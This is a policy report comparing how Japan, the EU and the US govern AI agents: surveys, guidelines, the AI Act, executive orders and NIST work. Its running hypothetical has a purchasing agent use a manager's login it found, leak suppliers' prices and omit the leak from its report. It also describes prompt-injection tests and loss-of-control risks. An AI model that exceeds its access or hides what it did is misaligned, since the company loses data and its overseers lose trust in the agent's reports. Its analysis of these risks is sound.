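Estimates of the share of large Japanese companies that use AI agents range from 6% to 87%. In November 2026, a marketing firm counted 66 companies in the TOPIX 100, an index of very large listed companies, that ran generative AI in production but only six that ran agents (久遠, *TOPIX100企業の生成AI本番運用66社、AIエージェントは6社にとどまる マーケティングプランナー調査*, 2026). Four months earlier, Microsoft's Japanese arm had said that 87% of the companies in the Nikkei 225, another share index, used agents (クラウド Watch, *日経225企業の87％がAIエージェント活用、カギは「組織の再設計」*, 2026).

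The two indexes share many companies, so different definitions probably explain most of the gap. A company that runs an agent in production relies on it for real work, while a company that "uses" agents may only have one team trying out a meeting assistant. Microsoft sells agents, so it has a reason to count generously, while an outside count may miss agents that companies have not made public. The lower figure counts agents more like the purchasing agent, which places real orders, but even a trial agent can leak a file if someone gives it real data.

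Serverworks, which sells cloud services, got a figure in between when it surveyed IT engineers. Of those surveyed, 52.7% worked for an employer that had introduced agents in at least some departments, and 81.1% said that agents make better judgements than people in at least some situations, according to クラウド Watch's *ITエンジニアの73.1％が「2030年時点でAIエージェントが一定程度業務を自律実行する」と予想、サーバーワークス調査* (2026). Those who said so may be right, but engineers who trust an agent's judgement are probably less likely to question what it does.

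Smaller companies are further behind. *国内企業の DX 動向・AI 活用動向のポイントを公開* (2026), a summary by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), reports that AI adoption is spreading mainly among large companies. *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態* (入谷, 2026) reports that 36% of the more than 1,100 companies JIPDEC surveyed in January 2026 had reached the stage of using AI at the level of their business. Both findings cover AI in general, so the shares for agents are presumably lower.

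Many companies also have no clear policy on AI. In MIC's 2026 white paper, 20.2% of Japanese respondents said this of their employer's approach to generative AI, compared with 7.8% in the United States. At such a company, an employee might connect an agent to a work mailbox without breaking any internal rule on AI. Another 68.9% of Japanese respondents said their employer had decided to use generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, up from 49.7% a year earlier but still below the United States (82.8%), Germany (82.2%) and China (95.4%).

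### Who knows the guidelines and who uses them

In October and November 2025, MIC surveyed the members of five associations about the AI Guidelines for Business and received 120 replies from 112 companies. In 81% of the replies, the respondent's department knew of the guidelines, but only 46% had used them in their work.

These figures probably overstate how widely the guidelines are used, and the share of all Japanese companies that use them is probably well below 46%. MIC picked three of the associations, which represent deep learning, IT services and corporate IT, for its 2024 survey because it already had ties with them and many of their members worked with AI. For 2025 it added a telecommunications association and the AI Governance Association, whose members joined specifically to work on managing AI risks. Companies that answer a ministry's questions about its guidelines are also likely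 to be more interested in them than most.

The survey also provides little information about agents. Only a third of respondents developed, provided or used "advanced AI", a category in which MIC combined agents with robots and AI that handles images and sound.

A year earlier, 79% of respondents had known of the guidelines and 40% had used them. MIC's 2024 survey had only 80 respondents, so the increase could be due to chance. It could also be due to the two new associations. In 2024, another 33% had used neither the guidelines nor the older texts they replaced, but planned to do so. MIC thought use might spread very quickly if it could show companies how to apply the text. An increase of six percentage points is disappointing by that standard.

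The checklist and worksheets that come with the guidelines did much worse. In 2024, 54% of companies knew of them and 9% had used them. Some respondents did not know how much they had to do before they could tick an item, which resembles the complaint that J-AISI sets no pass mark. Another respondent doubted that ticking every item would cover risks that have not yet appeared, and one had tried to read the guidelines and given up.

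Companies in the 2025 survey most often used the guidelines to write or update internal rules, give staff a common reference, or decide which risks mattered most. One had added them to its regular information-security assessment. Another read through them with the team at the start of each development project, and a third consulted them when reviewing contracts. An internal rule could change what an agent is allowed to access, but a company would also count as using the guidelines if it only mentioned them in a training course.

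MIC and METI are now running a wider survey, which began on 7 October 2026 and covers 32 associations as well as local governments, according to 日本時事新聞. It should give a more realistic picture, although it will still miss companies that don't belong to an association.

### Logs are a low priority

MIC also asked the respondents in 2025 which aspects of AI governance they considered most important. Each could choose up to five:

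| Aspect | Respondents who chose it (of 120) |
|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 67 |
| Preventing false information | 59 |
| Privacy | 48 |
| Staff education | 35 |
| Preventing unexpected results from improper use | 28 |
| Involving human judgement | 18 |
| Logs and other means of checking what an AI did | 17 |
| Explaining how the company follows the guidelines | 6 |

This order of priorities suits chatbots, which can give wrong answers or reveal personal data. It is less suitable for agents that misuse their access, because a company needs good logs to discover that an agent has hidden something. Some respondents may have counted logs as part of security, and the survey predates the ministries' addition of advice on agents to the guidelines. Still, companies with these priorities would have had few ways to detect the purchasing agent's use of a manager's login.

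### What companies have described

The appendix to the guidelines contains 11 columns on how companies govern AI. For version 1.2, MIC and METI updated the columns on NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT DATA. According to the ministries' summary, the updates cover how these companies analyse risks and how they have strengthened their organisation and revised their rules as they use more AI. The ministries also added columns on IBM, which has a Responsible Technology Board, and Amazon Web Services, which has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an eight-part AI governance policy.

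These descriptions cover general AI governance. The ministries' summary of the columns does not mention separate accounts for agents, limits on what an agent may do without approval, logs of its actions or the power to stop it. The companies may well have such controls but prefer not to publish details that attackers could use. Still, a manufacturer copying their example will find more help with setting up a committee than with deciding what its agent may access.

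Most of the columns are about technology companies, or about developing and providing AI rather than using it. The ministries plan to add columns on more business users, start-ups and smaller companies, and to move the columns into a separate volume. For agents, the most useful addition would be a column in which an ordinary company explains exactly which permissions it gave an agent and what it changed after something went wrong.

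LY Corporation, which runs the Line messaging app and Yahoo Japan, presented its approach to MIC's panel in October 2026. It set up a department for AI ethics and governance in October 2023, and it relies on internal rules, an advice desk and compulsory training for all staff. The company uses the guidelines to turn abstract principles into specific internal rules, and praised them as the only ones of their kind in Japan, 日本時事新聞 reported. None of the three measures is specific to agents. Training could teach a purchasing manager not to leave a login in a shared folder, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using one it found.

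In April 2025, 35 members of the AI Governance Association, which includes banks, insurers, manufacturers and IT companies, rated their own AI governance. They scored best on written rules and organisation and worse on transparency and technical safeguards, according to the association's slides from July 2025. One company assessed risks before it launched an AI system but was still considering whether to check regularly afterwards.

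Ten of the 35 companies already had AI whose output reached people outside the company without anyone checking it. The manufacturer does the same by letting its agent email suppliers. The results are more than a year old and rely on the companies' own ratings, which may be generous. Even so, these companies were unusually interested in AI governance.

Companies that only use AI scored lower than those that develop or provide it, especially on measures against specific risks. Hiroaki Sakuma, the association's secretary general, suspects that when companies buy AI as an online service, they leave safety to the vendor and can add few safeguards of their own. This is only partly true of agents, because the customer usually decides which accounts and folders to connect to them.

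### Guidance on human insiders

IPA, the agency that houses J-AISI's secretariat, also publishes guidelines for Japanese companies on preventing wrongdoing by insiders, such as employees who misuse their access. In the 2022 edition, it recommended five principles from criminology: make wrongdoing harder, make detection more likely, reduce the gain, reduce the pressures that lead to it, and leave no room for excuses.

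IPA wrote these principles for people, but a company could apply several of them to agents. Least privilege makes misuse harder, and logs make detection more likely. Reducing pressure may also help, since the purchasing agent broke the rules after it fell behind a target. A manager could tell an agent that it may report failure, or give it a target it can reach legitimately.

The principle about excuses applies less well to AI agents. Companies apply it by having employees sign confidentiality pledges and reminding them of the rules, which works partly because people fear punishment or shame. In Anthropic's experiments, explicit instructions made models misbehave less often but did not eliminate the misbehavior. A company that treats an agent exactly like a new employee may therefore rely too much on telling it what not to do.

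### What industry bodies add

The AI Governance Association turned its self-assessment into a tool that matches each question to the corresponding parts of the AI Guidelines for Business. Members can compare their scores with those of other companies. This partly answers the complaint that the guidelines are too abstract, because a company can see what its peers do.

ASPIC, Japan's cloud industry association, created a certification in 2026 for online services that include generative AI. An outside reviewer checks that the provider discloses facts customers can't easily see, such as which model the service uses and whether it trains on their data. ASPIC has certified 336 disclosures by ordinary cloud services since 2008. It says it based the new scheme on government policy, mainly the guidelines.

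This certification could help the manufacturer choose a provider and would show who built the model inside the purchasing agent. But a certified provider's agent could still behave badly, because the certification covers only whether the provider discloses information. The certification would be more useful for agents if providers also had to disclose what their agents log, how long they keep the logs and how a customer can stop an agent.

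Industry also helped write the guidelines. MIC and METI received 441 comments on the first draft in early 2024 from 47 companies and organisations. These included Fujitsu, SoftBank, the AI Governance Association and Keidanren, Japan's most influential business federation. Employees of Fujitsu, SoftBank, NEC, Google and Microsoft now sit on MIC's 32-member panel. Companies are more likely to follow advice they helped draft because they know it is practical, but they also have an interest in keeping it undemanding.

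### The study of twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares how governments outside the United States and China regulate general-purpose AI, the kind of model most agents run on. It covers only jurisdictions that have no developer of the most advanced models, including Japan, South Korea, the UK and the European Union.

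The researchers read the official texts and recorded every provision on four topics: assessing serious risks, testing AI, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They classified each document's legal force separately from its wording, so a non-binding guideline that says "must" was still recorded as non-binding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction. The data go up to 30 July 2026 and contain 382 provisions, only 22% of which are in binding law.

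Japan has 25 of these provisions, none of them in binding law. The count excludes the AI Promotion Act, presumably because the Act places no specific duty on general-purpose AI in any of the four areas. Japan is still one of only five jurisdictions with more than one provision in every area. The researchers also found that the government's guideline on buying and using generative AI is worded as a set of requirements, although it creates no duty that a court would enforce.

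The researchers' explanation comes from an interview with a Japanese expert, who said that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The expert gave the example of government guidance on screening telecoms suppliers on national-security grounds. It did not name a target, but everyone understood which supplier the government meant. On this account, companies face no fines but comply because they want government contracts and need to keep their place in supply chains.

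One anonymous interview is weak evidence for a claim about Japanese companies in general. Schwab and colleagues held it to check their legal findings, and they acknowledge that their data cover what the documents require, not what happens in practice. The example is also a special case, because telecoms carriers depend on MIC for licences and few would risk a dispute about national security. A parts manufacturer may not treat 150 pages of advice on AI the same way.

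They mention two similar cases abroad. In Chile, companies at first resisted a consumer agency's recommendation on AI transparency, but chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. In the United Arab Emirates, banks treat the central bank's guidance on AI as binding because they could lose their licences if they ignored it. These cases suggest that the effect is not unique to Japanese culture, and that guidance works best when the body issuing it has some other power over the companies.

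According to the study, both of Japan's provisions on reporting serious AI incidents concern the government's own use of AI, with one applying to a public body and the other to its suppliers. Because private companies have no comparable general duty to report, the number of publicly known incidents in Japan would be a poor guide to how often agents misuse their access.

### Why some companies comply and others don't

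In the survey, 81% of respondents knew of the guidelines, but only 46% had used them. That gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that Japanese companies generally obey ministry guidance, particularly as the sample is probably skewed in the guidelines' favour. Use is an imperfect measure of obedience, since a company may already do what the ministries recommend without consulting the text, or may quote the text in its AI policy and change nothing.

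The best explanation is that the pressure to comply depends on what a company stands to lose. Schwab and colleagues make this point about banks and their supervisors. The telecoms businesses of SoftBank and NTT have a similar relationship with MIC, and government suppliers have one with the ministries that buy from them. Most manufacturers have no such relationship with anyone who issues AI guidance.

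Customers can apply similar pressure. In MIC's 2024 survey, a vendor complained that some companies read the guidelines as rules to be followed exactly, and that several customers had asked it to comply with them. Such requests may be one of the main ways non-binding advice becomes binding in practice. Once a customer writes the guidelines into a contract, the two sides may disagree about what compliance means, because the guidelines are vague.

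Fear of liability gives companies another reason to follow the guidelines, since doing so can help their defence in court. But this may not persuade a company that has never had an incident.

Employees can also force a company to be more open. In 2019 IBM Japan announced that it would use AI in setting pay, drawing on 40 factors. Its union objected that the system might discriminate and that staff could not see how it reached its results. According to the AI Governance Association, which cites a report in the Asahi newspaper, the dispute went to Tokyo's labour relations commission and ended in a settlement in August 2024. The company agreed to disclose all the factors, explain how they relate to its pay rules, and disclose what the AI had suggested when a decision went against an employee. The union won more specific transparency than the guidelines require, though the case did not involve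 an agent misusing its access.

Some companies follow the guidelines because they find them useful. Respondents to MIC's 2025 survey said the guidelines had helped them understand the basic concepts, notice gaps in their own rules and write new rules faster. This fits MIC's description of the guidelines as a way to encourage voluntary action. The voluntary approach works for companies that already want to manage their AI risks and need a starting point, but not for those that see no reason to spend money on doing so.

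The members of J-AISI's task force, which included NEC, Fujitsu and NTT DATA, reported that it is difficult to show what a company gains from spending on AI safety. As a result, departments that want to use AI and those that manage risk disagree about budgets and priorities. Nobody can measure the leaks that a safeguard prevents, whereas the savings from an agent appear in the next quarterly report. If companies this large have trouble justifying the cost, smaller ones will probably do only what others require of them.

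### What might persuade the manufacturer

Few of these pressures affect the manufacturer that runs the purchasing agent. No supervisor inspects its use of AI. The customers who buy its parts have little reason to ask how it orders steel bolts. Its suppliers have more reason, because it holds their confidential prices, but a supplier that wants the next order may hesitate to make demands. A lawsuit is a threat only if someone discovers the leak and can prove it.

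The provider is under more pressure if it also sells to banks or ministries, which can insist on logs that cannot be altered, separate accounts for agents and a way to stop the agents. The manufacturer could then benefit from the same features even if it hasn't read the guidelines.

However, the manufacturer would still have to switch them on, and the manager's login would stay in the manufacturer's files whatever a bank demanded of the provider.

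## How European Union law treats the same risks

The European Union regulates AI through binding law enforced by fines. Its 2024 AI Act has two main sets of rules, one for risky uses of AI and one for powerful models. An ordinary AI agent can fall outside both. If the companies in the purchasing-agent example were in Europe, the developer of the underlying model would probably have demanding duties, while the manufacturer running the agent would have almost none.

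### Duties for risky uses and for powerful models

The first track covers "high-risk" AI systems. Most are either safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, or systems used for listed sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

Under Article 14, the AI provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the AI business user, which the Act calls a "deployer", must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous and keep its logs for at least six months. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, points out that the business user may organise this oversight in its own way. The two articles would turn much of J-AISI's advice on observation and control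 into law, but only for high-risk uses.

The second track covers general-purpose models, the kind most agents run on. Every developer of these models must document them and inform the companies that build on them. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce any systemic risks, protect it against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents. These duties apply at the stage where misalignment originates, a stage that Japan's industry-specific laws do not cover.

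### Why an agent can fall between them

The AI Act never mentions agents. The European Commission explains in its online answer to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate category. They usually count as AI systems built on general-purpose models, so the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models both apply.

Whether an agent is high-risk under EU law depends on the purpose its provider intends, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Working independently does not make an agent high-risk, and according to the law firm Arthur Cox, having a person involved does not remove the label. A tool that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk even if a recruiter makes every decision, while an agent that spends a company's money unsupervised normally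 is not. METI's liability guidance and J-AISI's autonomy scale both give much more weight to whether a person decides. The EU's approach makes sense for protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but it leaves out most harm that an agent does to a business.

On the second track, the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk. But that decision is about the model, so it doesn't depend on what a particular company lets its agent access.

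The Commission would treat an ordinary agent as high-risk if its provider markets it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the small print is not enough if the advertising promotes such uses. An agent can also become high-risk if a business user changes its purpose. The manufacturer would take on a provider's duties if it had its purchasing agent rank job applicants. The guidelines are non-binding, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expected the final version by the end of the year.

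Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that a fixed "intended purpose" suits agents badly because an agent chooses its own steps, which its developer cannot foresee. This is somewhat overstated, because a developer can test for familiar risks such as the misuse of an exposed login, even if it cannot predict that an agent will open a particular folder. Their objection to the Act's division of roles is stronger. They find no clear rule on who is responsible when a company connects a freely available model to a live database and so changes what the model can do.

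The Commission considered adding agents to the Act through an amending law but decided against it, according to Conventus Law. The final text of that law mentions "Agentic AI" once, in a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the Act, has invited bids for work on testing the safety and security of agents.

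### What applies in December 2026

That amending law is the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for regulated products. The main duties now stand as follows:

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | Maximum fine |
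|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices, such as harmful manipulation | Providers and business users | February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Support staff's knowledge of AI | Providers and business users | February 2025, weakened in July 2026 | Set by each member state |
| Document general-purpose models and reduce systemic risk | Model developers | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
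| Disclose that people are dealing with AI | Providers | August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Meet the rules for listed high-risk uses | Providers and business users | December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Meet the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Providers and business users | August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small ones. Developers that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

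The AI Office enforces the rules for models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. But under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone now supervises most systems made by the same company as the model they are built on (text reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If OpenAI sold the purchasing agent directly, the AI Office would be responsible for both the agent and the model. If a smaller company built the agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model, so the two would have to share information.

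Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to demand information from model developers, require them to reduce risks, fine them and examine their models, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For the systems it supervises, the Office can also inspect a company's premises, order the company to preserve data and impose daily penalties until it complies. Japan's government has no comparable power under its AI Promotion Act.

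The AI Office intends to use these powers sparingly. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. J-AISI's lower figure of about 60 may be older or cover only some of these teams.

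### Agents have to identify themselves

The EU's most specific advice on agents concerns Article 50, which requires providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how this applies to agents that manage correspondence, negotiate or buy things.

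Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether the agent will deal with people, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. The disclosure can be a label at the top of an email, but not a sentence in the terms and conditions. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, for example when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

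The second part of the disclosure, naming the person behind the AI, may be hard to enforce. Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Commission added the naming requirement in its guidelines, which don't bind the courts. The rule also doesn't cover messages that agents exchange without any person reading them, which could become a large gap if suppliers start using agents to answer purchasing agents.

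The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do. Matsushita discusses similar credentials in Japan. Proof of authority would be more useful against insider-style misbehaviour than an AI label, because another computer system could check that proof before letting the agent in.

### The code of practice and loss of control

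Article 55 is short, so a 2025 code of practice explains what developers of the most powerful models should do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and it lists misalignment and deception among the possible sources.

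A signatory first decides how much risk it will accept and how to measure it. It then tests what the model can do, such as evading human oversight, and what the model tends to do, such as acting against human intentions. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to reduce it before going ahead. It sends the AI Office a report on its findings, normally before release. J-AISI recommends similar tests but can't require a developer to carry them out or share the results.

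The code also comes close to treating an agent as an insider. Its security measures against insider threats cover models that sabotage the company or try to copy themselves out of it. Developers are supposed to run models in sandboxes partly for this reason. However, these measures protect the developer's own systems and would not protect a customer's price list.

The code's main weakness for agents in ordinary companies is that it covers only large-scale harm, and a developer could reasonably decide that leaks of parts prices fall far below that threshold. Each developer also sets its own limit on acceptable risk. Even so, a test for deception or evasion of oversight could reveal the same tendency that made the purchasing agent omit the leak from its report. The customer might never learn the result, because the code doesn't require the developer to send customers its full report.

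The code is voluntary, but it has more legal weight than Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It received a positive assessment in 2025, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Developers that didn't sign, such as Meta, must still comply with Article 55 and show in some other way that they do. The Omnibus removed the Commission's option of making an approved code apply to every developer.

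### Serious incidents and small ones

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The code sets deadlines for a first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

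Providers of high-risk systems will have a similar duty, but it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. The five-day deadline is meant for breaches of this kind. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with silence days before the Commission's power to fine developers took effect.

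The purchasing agent's leak would probably not be serious enough to report. The threshold limits how many trivial reports the AI Office receives, but it could also hide a pattern. If the same model leaked price lists at a hundred companies, each leak might be too small to report. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of EU and Californian law that found no mechanism for adding up related incidents and no duty to report near misses.

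### Software under the new product liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. This is the clearest difference from Japanese product liability law, which covers only movable goods. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

An injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the company was careless. The company that made the software and the maker of a defective component, which could include the AI developer, can both be liable. Either can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale while it still controls the software, for example through an update. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult,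 the court may presume a defect or a causal link. The company cannot exclude this liability by contract.

However, the directive covers only individuals' death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to their property, and the loss or corruption of their data. It excludes property used only for business and any data used for business. A family could claim if an agent deleted their photos, but not just because a shopping agent overspent on earphones, since the directive does not cover financial loss alone.

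None of this would help the manufacturer or its suppliers, because they are companies and their loss is purely financial. They would have to rely on national contract law and negligence rules, much as they would in Japan. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### If the purchasing agent ran in Germany

Suppose the manufacturer, the provider and the suppliers are all in Germany. Buying steel bolts is not a listed high-risk use, so Articles 14 and 26 would not apply, even after 2027, as long as the provider marketed the agent only for purchasing.

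The manufacturer's only relevant duty under the AI Act would be to support its staff's knowledge of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure any particular level of knowledge. Under the Act, the manufacturer could still give the agent access to a folder containing a manager's login, let it send emails unchecked and keep no logs. Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are stricter on these points but aren't binding.

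Data protection law would matter more if the leaked file contained personal data. The manufacturer would then have to protect the data properly and normally notify the authorities within 72 hours of discovering a breach. A list of parts prices would not usually trigger this duty.

The provider would have to make the agent identify itself, so the email containing the price list would say that an AI had sent it. This label would not prevent the leak, but it might weaken the supplier's excuse. A supplier that receives its competitors' prices from a labelled AI agent has more reason to suspect a mistake than one that thinks a person sent them.

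The developer would have by far the most obligations if its model posed systemic risk. It would have to test the model for dangerous tendencies, reduce the risks it found and answer the AI Office's questions. If the office suspected that the model often exceeded its authority, the office could demand the test results, which Japan's government cannot do. But the office would first have to learn of the problem, and nobody in this case would have to report the leak to it.

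In the variant, a supplier plants an instruction in an email. The developer would have to test its model against simulated attacks. The AI Act requires a whole system to resist attacks only if it is high-risk, so the provider would have no such duty. MIC's guideline on AI security is more useful to the provider because it recommends specific defences against prompt injection, although the provider would not have to follow them.

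### The argument over binding duties

The case for binding duties is strongest for model developers, because customers can't see inside a model or retrain it, and a developer under pressure to release quickly may not want to publish bad test results. None of the other jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues studied legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

Before enforcement began, researchers and campaigners wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. She also warned against ignoring loss of control just because no visible disaster has happened yet. This seems right, because an agent that hides what it does may give no early warning.

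The main complaints are about cost and delay. In the Omnibus, EU lawmakers acknowledged that late technical standards and slow preparations by member states had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council, which represents the member states, presented it as a step towards a more competitive Europe.

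For agents, the complaint about delay is more convincing than the one about cost. A company that uses an ordinary purchasing agent has few duties, so complying costs it little. But the rules for listed high-risk uses will start more than three years after the Act entered into force, and their basic categories predate the spread of agents. Japan's ministries took about a year to go from a footnote on agents' risks to a definition and recommended safeguards. The EU can compel developers to act, but it has been slower than Japan to decide what companies using agents should do.

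Enforcement also depends on politics. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price". Most developers of the strongest models are American, so the Commission may hesitate to fine one heavily.

### Which duties reach Japanese companies

The Act can apply to companies outside the EU, depending on what they sell there and where people use the results. The rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A Japanese company such as NTT or NEC would therefore have to document any general-purpose model it sold there, and would have additional duties on systemic risk only if the model were powerful enough.

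A Japanese provider that sells an agent in the EU must make it identify itself as AI. The same can apply if the provider sells the agent only in Japan but people in the EU use its output. The European Commission says that incidental or unforeseeable use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the rules. But suppose a manufacturer in Osaka uses a purchasing agent that writes to a steel company in Germany. If the provider designed the agent for international purchasing, it could hardly call this use unforeseeable.

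The manufacturer in Osaka would have almost no duties under the AI Act, because the disclosure rules for business users cover uses such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. A European subsidiary would have to support its staff's knowledge of AI. If the company used AI to select applicants for a job in Germany, it would also have to follow the high-risk rules from December 2027.

EU law may also affect agents in Japan indirectly, though scholars disagree about how much (Schwab and colleagues summarise the debate). A developer can write extra documents for its European customers only. But changing the model itself for each market is expensive, so safety training done for Europe is likely to benefit customers everywhere. The Japanese manufacturer might therefore get the safer model without the extra documents, and would have to ask its provider for any test results it wanted to see.

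## How the United States treats the same risks

The United States has no general federal AI law. For AI agents, the federal government relies on voluntary promises and technical guidance, much as Japan does. The states differ more from Japan, since California and New York have binding laws for developers of the most powerful models and several state attorneys general have sued OpenAI.

### Federal policy is mostly voluntary

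President Trump has set AI policy mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies but can't create a general duty for companies as a statute can. On 11 December 2025 he signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, the order describes state AI laws as a burden on innovation and directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge them.

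The order does not cancel any state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a milder bipartisan proposal in the House in June. By September, Senate negotiators had drafted a bargain in which states would lose their AI laws, but developers would owe a federal duty of care and the government could block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these proposals has become law, so developers still have to follow state rules.

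Trump signed another executive order on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Developers can refuse, and the government can't block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The review mainly concerns models with strong hacking skills, so it would probably reveal more about how useful a model is to an attacker than about whether it stays within its user's limits.

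The White House came closer to addressing insider-style misbehaviour by AI models on 29 September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed a two-page accord with Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says developers should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and then an outside auditor should check these controls, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports.

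Three of the signatories had reasons to accept the wording on unintended access. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed models that reached beyond their test environments.

The accord is soft law in the Japanese sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord is stricter than J-AISI in one respect, because J-AISI only recommends outside evaluation. But the auditor's findings go to the developer's board, and the accord gives business customers no right to see them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, though no federal AI law required it to.

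### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that companies may use or ignore. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest American counterpart to J-AISI, and it can't force companies to undergo testing.

The centre's early work on agents dealt with hijacking. In January 2025 it published tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to do office tasks while reading material that contained planted instructions. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best of the new attacks that testers wrote for this model succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but the gap is a good reason to distrust a security test that uses only published attacks.

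A year later, the centre asked companies and researchers how to secure agents. Its request covered prompt injection, tampered models, and models that do damage without an attacker because they pursue the wrong objective. MIC's guideline on AI security does not cover the last problem, which is the one the purchasing agent has.

NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, encourages open protocols for connecting agents to other systems, and funds research on agent security and identity.

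The work on identity matters most when an agent misuses its access, because ordinary logs don't show whether an action was taken by the agent or by the employee whose account it uses. In a concept paper from the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre proposed a project to demonstrate how a company could identify each agent, decide what it may do and link its actions to the person who authorised them.

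One building block is OAuth, a standard that already lets an app act for a user without learning the user's password. The app receives a token that works only for certain tasks and expires. A purchasing agent could have a token for reading past orders but not for the confidential price list. If the system holding the list also required more than a password, the agent could not have got in with the manager's login.

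NIST also asked how a company can apply least privilege when it can't predict everything an agent will need. An access token with too few permissions will stop the agent halfway through its work, and staff under pressure may then issue one with very broad permissions.

NIST's first documents contained more questions than answers. Japan's ministries instead published brief advice first, in March 2026, and started to reorganise it within months. NIST's approach is slower but may eventually help small firms more, because software makers can build a technical standard into their products. The Japanese advice is more useful to a company setting up an agent today.

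### Guidance from five countries' cyber agencies

The cyber agencies of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. The October draft of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business drew on this guidance, and the two documents have much in common.

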